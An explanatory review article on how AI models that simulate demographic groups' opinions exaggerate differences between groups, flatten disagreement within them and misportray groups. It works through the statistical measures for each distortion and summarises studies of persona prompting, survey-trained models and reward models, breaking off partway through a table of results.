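# Stereotype amplification in AI models of what demographic groups prefer

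## What group models are and how they can turn a group into a caricature

A group model is an AI model that predicts the opinions or preferences of a named demographic group, such as what women over sixty think of a tax or how offensive young Black readers would find a comment. Pollsters and market researchers use these predictions in place of survey answers. Computer scientists use them to replace annotators, who are paid to label text, and people whose preferences guide the training of another model. Group models are attractive mostly because they save time and money. A language model produces answers in seconds, whereas survey response rates have fallen for decades and each completed interview has become more expensive, as Ku, Liu and colleagues point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026).

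A group model may return a caricature of the groups it represents. Suppose that two groups, A and B, are the same size, and that 60% of A and 45% of B favour a policy. The between-group gap, meaning the difference between the two groups' average answers or shares of support, is 15 points. Each group also has a modal position, the answer that more of its members give than any other, which is support in A and opposition in B. If a model gives every member their group's modal position, A becomes unanimous for the policy and B unanimous against it. The gap grows from 15 points to 100, and the dissenters, 40% of A and 45% of B, disappear from the results. Total support barely changes, from 52.5% to 50%, so anyone who checked the model only against the national figure would miss the error.

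### Persona prompting and the case for it

The most common kind of group model is a general-purpose language model given a description of a person before the question. Persona prompting means telling a language model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as age, race or political party. Silicon sampling uses many such personas instead of people to answer a questionnaire.

The method and its name come from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020. A base model is trained only to predict text. Most of today's chat assistants are instruction-tuned, meaning developers have trained them further to follow instructions.

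Argyle and colleagues used data from real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large academic survey of US voters, in 2012, 2016 and 2020. They turned each respondent's data into a short first-person backstory covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other facts. They then measured the probability GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name as the next words after "In 2016, I voted for", and counted the more likely name as the vote. They drew the backstories from a survey because the internet text GPT-3 learned from over-represents some kinds of people. The survey supplies a representative mix, so the model only has to predict how each kind of person tends to answer.

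Whether it can do that depends on what they called algorithmic fidelity, which is how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background inside a model match those in real sub-populations. They argued that GPT-3 holds many sets of associations rather than a single bias, and that the right backstory selects among them. They proposed four criteria: readers cannot tell the model's text from human text; readers can infer the backstory from the answer; the answer follows naturally from the backstory; and the links between ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in human data. They set no numerical pass marks, but asked for repeated support across many groups and data sources.

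They found considerable support. The correlation between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020 (on a measure for two-way choices where 1 is perfect). The simulated vote matched the reported one in 85% to 89% of cases, whereas guessing the Democrat every time would have matched about 60% in 2012. The 2020 result is the most impressive because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. In another study, GPT-3 listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and its lists were mixed with those of real survey respondents. The 2,873 people who judged them thought that a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. In a third study, GPT-3 used a respondent's answers to eleven questions to predict the twelfth, and the associations between pairs of questions were close in strength to those in the human answers.

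That is a real case for group models, but the same vote data also show a weakness. GPT-3's predictions matched 97% of strong partisans' votes. For pure independents in 2020, they matched only 53%, little better than a coin toss, and the correlation was 0.02. Argyle and colleagues reply that independents are hard for anyone to predict, which is fair. Still, the backstories included party and ideology, which nearly determine how a strong Republican votes. When those two facts didn't settle the vote, GPT-3 did little to improve the prediction. Among Black respondents in 2012, agreement was 97% but the correlation was only 0.71. When almost everyone in a group votes the same way, a model can score very well on agreement by assigning the most common vote, yet be only moderately good at identifying the exceptions.

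Elections held after a model's training are a harder test. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic data with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The synthetic data typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and the polling averages by 6.4. Verasight sells surveys of humans, so it has an interest in the result, and 14 races is a small sample.

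### Who uses simulated respondents

Companies began using AI personas before the argument over them was settled. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure for how many people trust their doctors and nurses. The figure came from Aaru, a New York start-up that questions AI personas, but Axios did not at first disclose that the respondents were AI. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) recounts the episode and lists other users in Britain. The polling company YouGov bought Yabble, a synthetic-response firm, in 2024. Savanta, another research company, offers its clients on-demand personas and focus groups. A firm called Prime Radiant was building a tool for a mayoral campaign that would suggest what canvassers should talk about on each street.

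Some of the better results come from market research. PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive developed a method in which a language model writes a reaction to a product idea and software converts the text into a rating. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) reports that across 57 surveys on personal-care products, the method ranked ideas by purchase intent with about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer the same survey twice. A company choosing which toothpaste idea to develop may need only that ranking, even if the model is wrong about how older and younger people differ.

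Some firms build their personas from much more than a demographic description. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person, made from that person's earlier answers. The polling company Gallup and the start-up Simile made theirs from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's US panel. A set of twins becomes a group model when someone uses it to get a result for one group. According to Marlar and Ritter in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Gallup will not use simulated answers for its published population estimates, and it still has to test how well the twins reproduce known patterns across demographic subgroups. Pew Research Center interviews only real people.

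Some people object to group models on principle. *ai polls are fake polls*, an essay on Nate Silver's site, argues that a poll gathers new information, while a silicon sample gathers none and only models what a poll would find. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) allows the statistician's reply that there is nothing wrong with modelling if the aim is prediction. Both points can be true, because a group model is a forecast of what a group would say. The useful question is how that forecast goes wrong.

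### Models trained on survey answers

Group alignment means adapting a model to answer as a given demographic group does. Researchers can do this with a persona in the prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged, or by fine-tuning the model on the group's survey answers. The people doing this are mostly academics, and their motive is usually fair. Chat assistants lean toward Western and particular American opinions, so people who don't share them get an assistant built around someone else's values.

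In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from Pew's surveys as conversational queries and used them to train models for 13 American groups, among them Democrats, women and people on low incomes. They trained the models on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with one marked as preferred. For each group and question, the preferred response argued for the group's most common answer and the other argued for a different answer.

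Under that rule, group A would supply only pairs that favour the policy, and group B only pairs that oppose it. The minorities, 40% in A and 45% in B, would contribute nothing. Zhao and colleagues also dropped questions on which all the groups they were comparing had the same most common answer, since those don't help tell the groups apart. The training data therefore lean toward questions that divide people. Because a chat assistant takes one stance in a conversation, they test whether the model picks the group's most common stance, and they don't claim to reproduce the spread of opinion within the group. Problems would arise if someone used such a model as if it reproduced that spread.

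For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in an international values survey. They had language models turn each respondent's answers into scenarios with a preferred and a dispreferred response, producing about 500,000 comparisons. Someone with a minority view therefore yields pairs that favour that view. In the five countries they checked, respondents differed from their compatriots about as much in the new data as in the survey. The researchers then trained a model for each country, scored it against national averages and asked people which responses were typical of their country, but neither test would show whether the model had kept the minority views in the data.

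### Reward models and judges

The remaining kind of group model is the reward model, which scores responses. To train a chat assistant, a company collects preference pairs from people who read two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Nobody can read every reply that an assistant produces in training, so the company uses the pairs to train a reward model that gives high scores to the sort of reply people chose. Training then pushes the assistant toward replies that score well. Because the reward model stands in for the people who made the choices, the assistant learns whatever the reward model gets wrong about them.

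A language model can also do the scoring without such training if it is told to rate text as a member of a given group would. A model used this way is called a group-conditioned judge. One use is labelling online abuse, where people's views of what is offensive vary partly with their backgrounds. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), for instance, the model receives a social media post and an annotator's profile, then predicts how that annotator would rate the post and whether the annotator's group would find it more or less offensive than people in general.

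Simulated preferences are now also used to train AI assistants. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) simulated how 1,000 invented Americans, with backgrounds drawn from census statistics, would respond to an assistant that offers help unasked, and used the results to train one. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers the use of AI simulators to choose between responses in place of people. This is cheaper, but the simulators are more accurate for some people than for others, so the training data poorly represents the preferences of the rest. Once a model has been trained on a wrong preference label, the error is much harder to find than one in a poll estimate, which can be checked against a better poll.

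### Exaggeration, flattening and misportrayal

A group model can distort its subject in several distinct ways. Exaggeration means the model predicts a larger gap between groups than really exists. Flattening means it underestimates within-group variance, which is how much the answers of a group's members differ from each other. Misportrayal means the model's answers resemble what outsiders say about a group more than what the group's members say.

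The model that gave everyone in A and B the modal position exaggerated and flattened at the same time, which makes the two look like one fault. Change a single number and they separate. Suppose 55% of B favoured the policy, and not 45%. Both groups would now have the same modal position, the model would make both unanimous for the policy, and the real gap of 5 points would shrink to nothing. Flattening is total here and there is no exaggeration at all. The reverse case needs a question with more than two answers. On a five-point scale, a model could place A's average half a point too high and B's half a point too low while the members of each group stay exactly as scattered as they really are. (On a yes-or-no question the share in favour fixes the amount of disagreement, so in A and B the gap cannot widen without at least a little flattening.)

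A model misportrays a group when its answers resemble what outsiders imagine members would say more than what members say themselves, and it could do this while getting every percentage right. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked GPT-4 for views on immigration as a person with impaired vision. The reply focused on "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is how a sighted person might imagine that impaired vision shapes views on border policy. This reasoning would be a problem whether the persona supported or opposed more immigration. To test for misportrayal, the researchers collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders asked to speak as members, then measured which set the model's answers were closer to. When asked what life is like for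 people with impaired vision, four models from 2023 gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons. The researchers found no misportrayal on rating tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic.

In rating tasks, a model told to judge as a member of a group can exaggerate the differences between groups and understate the disagreement within them. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give the example of an angry, profane Reddit comment about men who make laws on women's bodies. Four men and four women had rated how offensive it was, and the average was the same for both groups. The men's ratings clustered near the middle of the scale, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one put it in the middle and one called it very offensive. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters put 84% of its probability on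 "not offensive at all" when told to judge as a woman, and 12% when told to judge as a man. The model produced a large gap where the human averages show none, and it lost most of the disagreement among the women. The example covers only one comment and eight raters, so it proves nothing about models in general.

Over-determination, which is related to flattening but distinct from it, means that group membership or persona traits explain more of the variation in a model's answers than in real people's. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the profile of one person in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers with those of the real people. The profile explained 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, compared with 70% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The two models differed only slightly in over-determination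 but much more in flattening, with GPT-5-mini's answers varying less overall than Gemini's. Suchecki and Florès also found that over-determined answers could either exaggerate or mute the differences between personas.

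## How amplification is measured

To say how much of the variation in answers a profile explains, as Suchecki and Florès did, researchers rely on a standard way of dividing variance. Variance is the average squared distance between the answers and their mean. If the people who answered belong to groups, it splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = between-group variance + within-group variance

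The between-group part of the variance in answers is the variance that would remain if everyone gave their group's average answer. The within-group part is the average of the variances inside the groups, weighted by group size. Eta-squared (η²) is the between-group part divided by the total variance. It is 0 when all groups have the same average answer and 1 when a person's group completely determines their answer.

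In the earlier example, 60% of group A and 45% of group B favour a policy. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the overall average is 0.525. Each group's average is 0.075 away from it, so the between-group variance is 0.075², or about 0.0056. The variance within a group is the share in favour times the share against, which is 0.24 for A and 0.2475 for B, or about 0.244 on average. Eta-squared (η²) is the between-group variance divided by the total variance, 0.0056 / 0.2494, or about 0.023. Despite the 15-point gap, group membership accounts for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. If a model gives every member their group's most common answer, the gap becomes 100 points, the within-group variance falls to zero and η² rises to 1.

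In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) define the stereotyping index as the model's η² minus the human η². A positive index indicates over-determination. The index is about 0.98 for the model that makes A and B unanimous.

Eta-squared needs answers that work as numbers. "Very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" can become 1, 2 and 3, but there is no natural order to "most people can be trusted", "can't be too careful" and "depends". For such questions Chen and colleagues use Cramér's V, which compares the real table of answers with the table one would expect if group and answer were unrelated. With 100 people in each group, the expected number of supporters is 52.5 in both A and B, and the real numbers, 60 and 45, are each 7.5 away. Squaring the difference in each of the table's four cells, dividing it by the expected count and adding up the results gives a total,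 known as chi-squared, of 4.51. Then

V = √(chi-squared / (n × (k − 1)))

where n is the number of people and k is the number of groups or the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller. Here V is √(4.51/200), or 0.15, and under modal answers it is 1. (With two groups and two answers V is the square root of η², so a V of 0.15 is a much weaker link than an η² of 0.15.) The companion to the stereotyping index is the model's V minus the human V.

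Both measures come out too high in small samples, because chance differences between groups look like real ones. If answers had nothing to do with group membership, η² would average (g − 1)/(n − 1) for g groups and n people. Chen and colleagues calculate the human figures from thousands of respondents but the models' figures from only about 100 per question. When they sort people into seven categories of political view, chance alone would give the model an η² of about 0.06. Their confidence intervals don't remove this bias, because they come from resampling the same respondents. The bias is far too small to explain their most striking result, an η² of about 0.67 where the human figure is 0.015, but it could account for most of an index of 0.05.

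### Why the gap and the variance need separate numbers

Eta-squared is a ratio, so it can rise even when a model doesn't exaggerate the gap between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size answer on a five-point scale, with averages of 2.8 and 3.2 and a variance of 1.0 within each group. A model that reproduces both averages exactly but cuts the variance to 0.25 raises η² from 0.038 to 0.138, which gives a stereotyping index of +0.10. A model can also exaggerate the gap and still have an index of zero, if its answers vary more within each group than people's do.

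| | Gap between averages | Within-group variance | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.038 |
| Right gap, too little disagreement | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.138 |
| Gap too wide, too much disagreement | 0.6 | 2.25 | 0.038 |

Studies of whether a model exaggerates or flattens therefore have to report the gap and the variance separately. If they state the gap in standard deviations, they have to use the same standard deviation for the model and for real people. Otherwise, the same gap of 0.4 would be 0.4 standard deviations among real people and 0.8 in the model with too little disagreement. Chen and colleagues also report the gap, as a ratio. They divide the difference between the highest and lowest group shares in the model by the same difference among humans, which gives 6.7 for A and B under modal answers. This ratio is easy to understand but becomes very large when the real gap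 is close to zero, so the gap in points should be reported beside it.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people do, but they correctly predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four groupings tested. A single η² would have combined this success and failure in one number. Qin, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation*, also use separate measures for the spread of answers within groups, the distances between groups and the strength of association. They surveyed 594 Americans about climate change and compared six ways of describing respondents to a model. None was best on every measure, and gains on one could come with losses on another.

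Much of the apparent conflict over whether models "flatten" groups disappears once variation within groups is measured separately from differences between them. When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson wrote that models flatten groups, they meant that the simulated members of a group were too alike. Chen and colleagues write that models over-determine demographics and do not flatten them, but they use "flattening" to mean erasing the differences between groups. Both claims are true of a model that gives everyone their group's most common position, when that position differs between groups.

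Studies disagree about whether models exaggerate the differences between groups. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, describe work by Boelaert and colleagues in which models' answers varied much less between subpopulations than people's answers do. The kind of model may explain part of the disagreement. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had three base models and their instruction-tuned versions answer 59 questions about the economy as members of six American groups. For each pair of groups they calculated the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of one group's answers that would have to change for the two groups' answers to have the same distribution. These distances were about 70% as large as the human ones in the base models and about twice as large as the human ones in the instruction-tuned models.

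The doubling is weaker evidence of wider gaps than it looks, because total variation distance also grows when answers within each group become more alike. If the answers in the five-point example followed bell curves, cutting the variance within each group from 1.0 to 0.25 would nearly double the distance between the groups, from 0.16 to 0.31, without moving either average. Grief-Albert and colleagues did find that the instruction-tuned models' answers were far more alike in wording than the base models'. The 70% figure is similarly ambiguous, because too much variation within groups would shrink the distances between them.

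### Why a caricature can score well on accuracy

Researchers often test a group model by counting how often it gives the same answer as a real person. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 60% of group A and 55% of group B, which are the same size, choose their group's most common one. A model that always gives the most common answer matches 60% of people in A and 55% in B, or 57.5% overall. A model that draws its answers at random in the true proportions matches a person in A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, and a person in B with probability 50.5%, for an overall accuracy of 51.25%. The model that describes both groups perfectly therefore scores about six points lower than the one that reduces each group to its most common answer.

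Li and colleagues prove that whenever a group's opinion is divided, a model can maximize its expected accuracy by always giving the most common answer. If a share pᵢ of the group holds opinion i, and the model gives that opinion with probability qᵢ, the expected accuracy is the sum of pᵢ × qᵢ over all the opinions. That sum can't exceed the largest p, and it equals the largest p when the model gives only the most common answer. They also checked the result on an abortion-law question from the 2020 American National Election Studies, using 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. Weighted by population, always giving the most common answer scored 0.56, GPT-4 scored 0.49, and exactly matching the real distribution of answers scored 0.44.

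Other researchers score only the model's most probable answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) shows that this method can't distinguish a perfect model from a caricature. If 60% of people in A express support, a perfect model gives support a probability of 60% and a caricature gives it 100%, but both count as predicting support. The method hides more error when a group is more divided. If a group splits evenly over four answers, a model that puts all its probability on one of them has misplaced three-quarters of it, yet its accuracy is no worse than the perfect model's.

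Proper scoring rules avoid this by scoring the probabilities themselves. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) defines a scoring rule for forecasts as proper if the perfect probabilistic forecast gets the best expected score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a model gave to an outcome and the result, coded as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. Lower is better on both, and both reverse the ranking of A and B.

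| | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal answers | 57.5% | 0.425 | infinite |
| True proportions | 51.25% | 0.244 | 0.681 |

The caricature's log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to answers that 40% of A and 45% of B choose. If it gave those answers 1% instead, its log loss would be 1.96, still almost three times the loss from the true proportions. The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a 99% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98 but a log loss of 4.6. Log loss is therefore the stricter test of a model that gives too little probability to minority answers, though a single zero in the model's output can make its whole score infinite.

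Even a perfect model scores above zero if it knows only a person's group, because it can't know whether that person is one of the group's dissenters. The 0.244 in the table is exactly the within-group variance of A and B. Scores therefore need to be compared with a reference. Chen and colleagues used a lookup table that predicts a person's answer from those of real respondents with similar demographics. On American questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the lookup table's accuracy of 0.589 but did slightly worse on log loss (0.84 against 0.81) and Brier score (0.52 against 0.50). Their Brier scores run higher than those above because they add the squared errors over all the options. Neither log loss nor the Brier score shows why a model did worse, since both get worse when a model is too certain and when it gets a group's average wrong.

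### Distances between answer distributions

A survey usually records answers from many members of a group, so researchers can also compare the group's whole distribution of answers with the model's. Total variation distance measures the share of answers that shift between the two distributions, but not how far they shift. If the model's distribution differs only in shifting 10% of the group from "agree" to "strongly agree", the distance is 0.10, the same as if it had shifted them to "strongly disagree". Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, multiplies the share shifted by the number of steps, so on a five-point scale these two errors give distances of 0.10 and 0.30.

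*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which compares the opinions of reward models with those of people, uses Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered ones, which have no steps between them to count. Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it gives the same result in either order, unlike the older Kullback-Leibler divergence on which it builds. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) notes that swapping the human and model distributions in Kullback-Leibler divergence could change the conclusion about whether a model represents people well. It also objects that the choice of distance can be arbitrary, and that without a baseline one can't tell whether a given value is large.

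The results in *Emulate or Estimate?* support both objections. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared their base models with a benchmark that spreads answers evenly over the four options. The base models beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 on total variation distance. Their average total variation distances, between 0.25 and 0.27, were close to the benchmark's 0.27, though they might look respectable without that comparison.

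*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of simulated business decisions, splits its Wasserstein distances into a mismatch in the average and a mismatch in the spread. Researchers can then see whether a new prompt corrected the average answer, restored the variety of answers, or did both.

Any distance measure can miss amplification if researchers calculate it for the whole population instead of for each group. The modal answers for A and B barely changed the national figure, and if real support had been 60% in A and 40% in B, the errors would have cancelled out and the national distance would have been zero. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for probabilities on American questions. Its overall distribution was very close to the human one, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its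 stereotyping index in the same test was positive. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study by Bisbee and colleagues, in which average feelings towards political groups resembled those of real Americans but the simulated subgroups were more partisan.

Checking a model's estimates for each group separately is better than checking them for all groups combined, but it can still miss amplification because small errors in opposite directions add up. If true support is 60% in group A and 45% in group B, and a model estimates 65% and 40%, each estimate is only 5 points off, which most researchers would call a good match. But the gap between the groups has grown from 15 points to 25.

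Researchers can also get a model's answer for a group in more than one way. They can prompt it as "a woman", or prompt it as many women of different races, religions and levels of education and average the results. In a real survey the two results must match, because both come from the same women. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers on abortion did not match. When its personas specified no more than sex, race and education, GPT-4 most often answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When they also specified religion, it most often answered that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. The same model can therefore produce different gaps between the same groups, so a reported gap is hard to interpret unless the researchers also describe the personas they used.

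### Measuring caricature in free text

Comments, essays and interview answers have no answer options to count. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) introduced the first systematic test for caricature in such text. The name stands for the four dimensions they use to describe a simulation: the speaker's context (including the wording of the prompt), the model, the persona and the topic. They follow an older definition, in which a caricature must individuate its subject (make it recognisable) and exaggerate the features that do so.

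One test case is a nonbinary person commenting on computers and electronics in an online forum. The model writes three sets of 100 comments: one as a nonbinary person on that topic, one as an unspecified "person" on the same topic, and one as a nonbinary person with no topic given. The last set shows what the model associates with the persona alone.

To test individuation, the researchers turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They train a simple classifier on 80% of the comments to distinguish the nonbinary person's comments about computers from the unspecified person's, then test it on the other 20%. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the simulation can't be a caricature and the test ends there.

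To test exaggeration, they find the words that are significantly more common in the comments with a persona but no topic, and those significantly more common in the comments with a topic but no persona. Averaging the embeddings of the sentences that contain each set of words gives two points, and the line between them runs from "about the topic" to "about the persona". They then measure how far the comments under test lean towards the persona end, and rescale the result:

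exaggeration = (tested comments − topic only) / (persona only − topic only)

A score of 0 means the comments lean no further towards the persona than comments from an unspecified person. A score of 1 means they lean as far as comments written with no topic, as if the model had ignored the question and written about the persona's identity.

Cheng and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4 with 15 personas. The classifier could pick out every persona, and in simulated interviews it was right more than 95% of the time for each, so individuation did little to separate good simulations from bad ones. Exaggeration was more informative, and in the forum setting it was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific questions, and the score fell as the researchers made the health topic more specific.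 When commenting on computers, the nonbinary persona wrote mostly about identity and activism, while the unspecified person wrote about computers.

The test is seriously limited because it uses no human text. Its zero point is the model's own portrayal of a "person", and earlier research found that such defaults tend to be Western, white and male. A high score therefore shows that the model writes a great deal about a persona's identity, but not whether real members of the group would do the same. Because the score is an average over 100 comments, it would also miss a loss of variety among them. It misses some stereotypes too. When GPT-4 was asked to write as a woman and given no topic, it praised a new vacuum cleaner, yet the woman persona had one of the lower scores.

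In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. They removed words that simply repeated the persona, then counted those that were unusually common for one group compared with white or male personas. They also measured variety within each group, which *CoMPosT* leaves out, by averaging the distance between the embeddings of its descriptions. Nonbinary personas had the most distinctive vocabulary and the least variety, and Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also had distinctive vocabulary and little variety. These groups were among the most exaggerated in *CoMPosT*, so the pattern does not seem to be limited to GPT-4 or to one way of measuring. However, the study still compared personas only with other personas. Testing whether real people write this way requires collecting their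 writing, as Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson did.

Michailidis and colleagues extend the study of caricature from what personas write to how they behave as a group, and compare the personas with people. They built personas from real respondents' answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies and placed up to 500 of them on a simulated version of Twitter. Before the simulation, each persona rated its own party and the opposing party from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the gap between the two ratings with the gap among the real respondents. Afterwards, they compared the share of links between supporters of different parties with the share in two real Twitter networks. With full personas, the simulated network split almost completely along party lines. Removing a few openly partisan statements from the descriptions brought the share of cross-party links close to that of the real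 networks, but no version of the personas matched every benchmark. The Twitter benchmarks are rough because one network consists of people who follow politicians and the other of US legislators, and neither group is much like the ordinary voters on whom the personas were based.

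## Evidence that models exaggerate differences between groups

People exaggerate the differences between groups too. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain this with an idea from psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A trait seems representative of a group when it is much more common in that group than in a comparison group, even if it is rare in both. Many Americans think of Floridians as elderly, yet only about 17% of Floridians are, and the largest age bracket in the state is 19 to 44. But Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of people over 65, so people think of them first and give them too much weight.

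Bordalo and colleagues measure how representative a trait is with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of the group with the trait / share of the comparison group with the trait

If 60% of group A and 45% of group B favour a policy, supporters are 1.33 times as common in A as in B (60/45), and opponents are 0.73 times as common (40/55). Someone thinking about A will therefore overestimate its share of supporters, and someone thinking about B will overestimate its share of opponents. Because these ratios depend on both groups, beliefs about one group should change when people compare it with a different one. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by showing participants a group of everyday objects beside a second group. When they changed only the second group, participants' estimates of the first group shifted towards whatever had become distinctive about it.

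Stereotypes of this kind contain a "kernel of truth", because they start from a real difference and enlarge it. For averages, the theory gives a simple formula:

believed mean = (1 + γ) × the group's real mean − γ × the other group's real mean

Here γ (gamma) is the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose that it is the same for both groups, and call their real means a and b. Then the believed gap is

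[(1 + γ)a − γb] − [(1 + γ)b − γa] = (1 + 2γ)(a − b)

With a γ of 0.5, people would believe that 67.5% of A and 37.5% of B favour the policy, which doubles the gap from 15 points to 30. A γ of 0 means beliefs are accurate. A negative γ shrinks the gap, and a γ below −0.5 reverses its direction.

How much people exaggerate differences between groups depends on the subject. Bordalo and colleagues found that Americans overstate the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and do so more on issues where some answers are much more common in one party than the other. Earlier research suggests that people exaggerate age differences too. On race and gender, however, many studies found that people's beliefs were roughly accurate, while others found that people overestimated or underestimated the differences. A model that exaggerated every difference between groups would therefore exaggerate more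 consistently than people do.

### How models place Democrats and Republicans

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used the formula to compare models with people. The study took ten questions from the American National Election Studies, nine of them with seven-point scales. On health insurance, for instance, 1 stands for a government plan and 7 for private insurance. Survey respondents placed themselves on each scale, which gives the real averages for Democrats and Republicans. They also placed the two parties, which shows where people believe each party stands. Six language models then placed each party 20 times.

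On health insurance, the real averages were 4.9 for Republicans and 3.1 for Democrats, a gap of 1.8 points. People's estimates were 5.13 and 2.88, a gap a quarter larger than the real one. GPT-3.5's estimates were 6.9 and 2.3, a gap about two and a half times the real one.

Jeoung and colleagues calculated γ from the Republican averages. The table shows their mean for people and four of the models, and the median and range of their results for individual topics.

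| | Mean γ | Median γ | Lowest and highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.12 | −0.95 to 3.26 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0 to 2.36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.56 | −1.14 to 4.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 1.35 | 0.55 to 3.44 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.48 | 0.42 to 3.32 |

The other two models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 8B, had means of 0.76 and 0.59, so all six exaggerated more than people did.

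γ varies widely across topics partly because it divides the error by the real gap. On women's rights, Republicans and Democrats differed by only about 0.3 points. People placed Republicans 0.9 points too high, which is less than one step on the scale but produces a γ above 3. A single topic like this can dominate the mean. The median γ for people is only 0.12, and the models' medians are well above that, so the difference between models and people does not depend on a few unusual topics.

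γ can also differ between the parties, so these values can't be put straight into the formula for the gap. On health insurance, GPT-3.5 had a γ of 1.11 for Republicans, but its placement of Democrats implies a γ of only 0.44. The gap therefore grew by a factor of about 2.6 (1 + 1.11 + 0.44), whereas using the Republican value for both parties would give 3.2.

The models did not always exaggerate differences. Llama 2 placed both parties at 4 on the legal rights of people accused of crimes, which erased a real gap of half a point. Jeoung and colleagues also used a questionnaire about moral values that 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats had answered. Most models exaggerated how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority, but distorted their views on harm and purity very little. Llama 3 8B had a mean γ of −0.33 on this questionnaire, and Llama 2 was almost exactly right on average.

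Some results fit the idea that models give distinctive answers too much weight. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer was 4, but the most distinctive was 6, which was 2.36 times as common among Republicans as among Democrats. Models placed Republicans up to 2 points too high on this question. On a scale from liberal to conservative, where the most common answer was also the most distinctive, the largest error was 0.9. Two topics are too few to establish the pattern.

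A more serious problem is that the real averages describe a party's voters, while the models had to place the party itself. A party's politicians may stand further from the centre than its voters, in which case some of the apparent exaggeration is accurate. The survey also goes back decades, and a model may be describing the more polarised parties of recent years. People also had to place the parties, so the difference between voters and politicians affects the comparison between models and people less than the survey's long time span does. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

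### Four models against a lookup table

Chen and colleagues avoided the ambiguity about parties by asking models to answer as individual people. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. For each question, they gave a model the demographic profiles of about 100 respondents and asked for each person's answer. In a second version, they asked for the probability of each possible answer. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

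To find out whether the language models added anything, Chen and colleagues built four predictors that don't use one. The simplest always gives the most common answer to a question. The second is a lookup table that bases its prediction on real people with similar demographics, or on a broader group if there are fewer than 20 of them. The other two are standard statistical methods, logistic regression and a random forest. They fitted all four to half of the respondents and tested them on people from the other half.

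| Single-answer prompt | American attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
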